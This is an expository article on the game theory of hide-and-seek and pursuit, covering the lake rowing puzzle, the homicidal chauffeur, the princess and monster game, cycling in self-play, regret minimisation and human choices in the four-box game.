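The seeker's best strategy is to choose row 2 and column 1 with probability 5/11 each and column 2 with probability 1/11, and never to choose row 1. If the designer raised the entry of 1 to 2, the hider's best strategy would be to use the two cells on the other diagonal instead, and the value of the game would rise to 1.

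Finding the set with the largest sum is the same as the assignment problem in economics, which is to match workers to jobs so as to maximize their total output. *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (Adler, Bullinger and Vazirani, 2024) extends this connection to a much wider range of linear programs, where solving the program also gives the game's value and the best strategies for both sides.

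### Rowing boats, cars and dark rooms

In a chase, the players also move, and small differences in speed or agility can decide who wins. Robertson's *The Homicidal Chauffeur and Other Games* begins with a woman in a rowing boat on a circular lake and a villain on the shore waiting to catch her when she lands. He runs four times as fast as she rows, but she can outrun him on land.

If she rows straight from the centre to the shore, she covers one radius while he needs to run at most half the circumference, or π radii. He runs four times as fast as she rows, so he needs at most π/4 ≈ 0.785 of her time and catches her. But she can first row in a small circle around the centre. If its radius is less than a quarter of the lake's, she goes around it faster than he can run around the shore, and eventually the centre lies between them. She then heads straight for land. This works if the remaining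 distance is less than 0.785 radii, so any circle with a radius between 21.5% and 25% of the lake's will do.

The rules favour the rower from the start, but someone who had only seen her row straight for the shore would conclude that they favour the runner. If he ran five times as fast as she rowed, no circle would be both small enough for her to get opposite him and large enough for her to then reach the shore first, so the trick would fail.

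The homicidal chauffeur is the best-known game from Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s. A car chases a slower pedestrian across an endless car park. The car has a minimum turning radius, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. The car wins if it gets within a set distance of the pedestrian, called the capture radius.

The result depends on two ratios. Let v be the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's, and c the capture radius divided by the turning radius. According to Robertson, the car can always catch the pedestrian if

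c > θ sin θ + cos θ − 1, where sin θ = v.

If c is below this limit, the pedestrian can escape forever unless it starts too close to the car. The table gives the limit for a car with a turning radius of 6 metres.

| Pedestrian's speed, as a share of the car's | Smallest c for certain capture | Capture radius needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.03 | 0.19 m |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.77 m |
| 80% | 0.34 | 2.05 m |
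| 90% | 0.44 | 2.66 m |

The pedestrian survives by stepping to the side, into the area that the car can't turn sharply enough to reach. If the pedestrian moves at half the car's speed and the capture radius is 0.5 metres, the pedestrian can escape when the car's turning radius is 6 metres (c = 0.08) but not when it is 3 metres (c = 0.17). The car may have to drive away first to make room for its approach, and a learner rewarded for getting closer at every step would find it hard to discover this.

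In *The Homicidal Chauffeur*, Merz (1971) set out to solve the game for every combination of the two ratios and found more than 20 different forms of solution. He writes that researchers had mistakenly believed there was little left to learn about it. They had underestimated what simple rules allow, as OpenAI's team did after the ramp defence.

Merz assumes that each player always knows exactly where the other is. In Isaacs's princess and monster game, the players move around a completely dark room and neither knows where the other is. The monster wins when it comes within a small capture radius of the princess, who tries to delay this for as long as possible. Shmuel Gal solved the game in the late 1970s. The princess should go to a random place, stay there for a while, and then go to another random place. The monster should divide the room into narrow rectangles, search one at random, and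 then pick another.

A monster moving at speed w with a small capture radius r searches an area of about 2rw per second. The value of the game, which is the average time the monster takes to find the princess, is therefore roughly A/(2rw) seconds in a room of area A. In a room of 20 by 20 metres, with a capture radius of half a metre and a speed of 1 metre per second, this is 400 seconds. If the princess could not move, the monster could sweep the room without repeating itself and would find her in about 200 seconds on average, so being able to move doubles her time.

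A time limit would help the princess too. If the game ended after 144 seconds, the monster would catch her only about 30% of the time. A larger room would also favour her, but in the chauffeur game a fast, agile car wins even though the car park is endless.

Even a small change, such as putting both players on a line, can make the game much harder to solve. Suppose the line has length 1 and the monster moves at speed 1. The monster can start at a random end and go straight to the other. A princess who waits in the middle and runs to a random end just before the monster arrives then survives for 0.75 time units on average. A more complicated search reduces this by about 8.6%, to roughly 0.69, but nobody has proved that it is the best possible.

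### Why play can circle around a fixed value

Play between two learners may not settle even when the game has a known value. With two spots and one look, hide-and-seek is matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. The value is 50%, and both players should choose each spot half the time. *Alignment Games* (2025) has a version with costs c₁ and c₂ for the two places, in which the best strategy is still 50–50 and the value is (c₁ + c₂)/2.

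Suppose each player always chooses what would have worked best in the previous game.

| Game | Hider | Seeker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spot A | Spot A | Found |
| 2 | Spot B | Spot A | Hidden |
| 3 | Spot B | Spot B | Found |
| 4 | Spot A | Spot B | Hidden |
| 5 | Spot A | Spot A | Found |

Game 5 is the same as game 1, and the players repeat this loop forever. The evolved robots that returned to old tactics did something similar.

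Smaller adjustments don't solve the problem. Suppose the hider uses spot A 60% of the time and the seeker checks it 50% of the time. The seeker checks A more often, so the hider begins to avoid it, and the seeker follows. In a simulation where each player changes its probability at every step by a quarter of the slope of its winning chance, the hider's share for A goes from 60% to 57.5%, 52.5%, 46% and 38% in five steps, while the seeker's rises to 65% and then begins to fall. The two probabilities circle the 50–50 point, and their distance from it grows by about 12% with every step.

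However, the average of their play can behave much better than their current play. Regret minimisation theory makes this precise. A learner's regret is how much better it would have done, on average, if it had always made the single choice that turned out best. In the first four games above, the hider escaped twice. It would also have escaped twice by always choosing A or always choosing B, so its regret is zero.

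Let F(h, s) be the chance that seeker strategy s finds hider strategy h. Let h̄ and s̄ be each side's average strategy over all the games, and F̄ the average rate at which the seeker found the hider. Then

- seeker's regret = max F(h̄, s) − F̄, taken over all seeker strategies s;
- hider's regret = F̄ − min F(h, s̄), taken over all hider strategies h.

Adding the two lines cancels F̄ and leaves the sum of the two sides' exploitabilities. So if both regrets shrink towards zero, the average strategies approach perfect play and F̄ approaches the value. Methods that gradually move probability towards choices that have done well guarantee this. With two choices, a standard method keeps each player's regret below 0.6 percentage points after 10,000 games, so the exploitabilities of the two averages add up to at most 1.2 points.

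The players' latest strategies may still be anywhere on the circle. To play the average strategy, a hider would have to pick one of its earlier versions at random for each game, which is different from using the most recent network or averaging the networks' parameters. The guarantee also applies only to learners that minimise regret, which nobody has shown for the large networks in the hide-and-seek experiments.

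### Do the cycles disappear at the top?

Self-play would be a poor way to train anything if every game were like matching pennies. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy have a different structure. Players get better with practice and consistently beat weaker players, but players of similar strength have different styles that beat one another in cycles. A plot of this structure, with strength as height and the amount of cycling as width, looks like a spinning top. It is narrow at the top because style matters less at the highest level, and at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everybody.

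Part of the argument is a proof that if each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves while both can still win or lose, the game has a cycle of 2ⁿ strategies, each beating the next. Each strategy begins by announcing its own number, then plays to win or loses on purpose, depending on the opponent's number. Strategies built this way can produce any pattern of wins and losses. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies, while Go allows at least 1,000 bits and so has cycles of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Rock-paper-scissors allows none because the first move ends the game.

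But nobody would play this way to win, and the proof only establishes that long cycles exist. Czarnecki and colleagues rely on experiments to show the shape of the top. They created about 1,000 players per game, mostly by varying how far ahead search programs looked, and included some that tried to lose. They found the mixture of players that forms an equilibrium, removed those players, and repeated this with the rest. The size of each removed group shows how much variety matters at that level, and in the real games tested, the groups were largest at the middle levels.

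In simple training experiments with these players, training went around in cycles when the population of opponents was small, but above a certain population size it usually reached the strongest player. This fits the results with pools of old opponents in the drone studies.

The evidence is limited because a thousand players are a tiny sample of the more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies in noughts and crosses, and because programs that search further ahead may naturally line up by strength. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found that in three of the games that Czarnecki and colleagues classify as having this structure, including a set of StarCraft II agents, the number of cycles was strongly correlated with strength, unlike in the board game Hex. Even very strong players can be part of a cycle, as when KataGo lost to an opponent that amateurs could beat.

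Pure hiding games may not fit the pattern. In Colonel Blotto, where players secretly divide troops among battlefields, the groups of strategies kept growing towards the top, because the best players must mix many of them. The four-box game is similar, because a perfect hider must use all four boxes equally. In OpenAI's game, a locked fort works even if the seekers know where it is, so strong hiders may need less variety. Czarnecki and colleagues also have each pair of players swap roles, which cancels any advantage the rules give one role. So a narrow top would make training more stable, but wouldn't show whether hiders or seekers win there.

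### How people choose

In an experiment by Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller (1997), in *Naive Strategies in Competitive Games*, people played the four-box game with boxes labelled A, B, A, A. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, give the choices of 53 hiders and 62 seekers:

| | A | B | A | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hiders** | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| **Seekers** | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |

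Both sides favoured the third box, probably because it has neither an unusual label nor a place at the end. With these choices, seekers would find the prize 32% of the time, above the game's value of 25%, because hiders were predictable. A seeker who always opened the third box would have won 40% of the time. Seekers were predictable too, and a hider who always used the last box would have lost only 11% of the time. Crawford and Iriberri explain the pattern by supposing that people reason in a limited number of steps, starting from the idea that an unthinking opponent would choose a box that stands out. A hider who takes one step avoids those boxes and uses the third, a seeker who takes two steps expects this and looks there, and others reason further. Crawford and Iriberri estimate that somewhat more people reason at the higher levels in this game than in others, perhaps because the problem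 is so easy to see. Their model fitted these data slightly worse than rival models did, but predicted behaviour in a similar game better. Other economists later questioned how well it carries over to different games, and Crawford replied in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames* (2018). The data come from first attempts, and people might get closer to 25% with practice.
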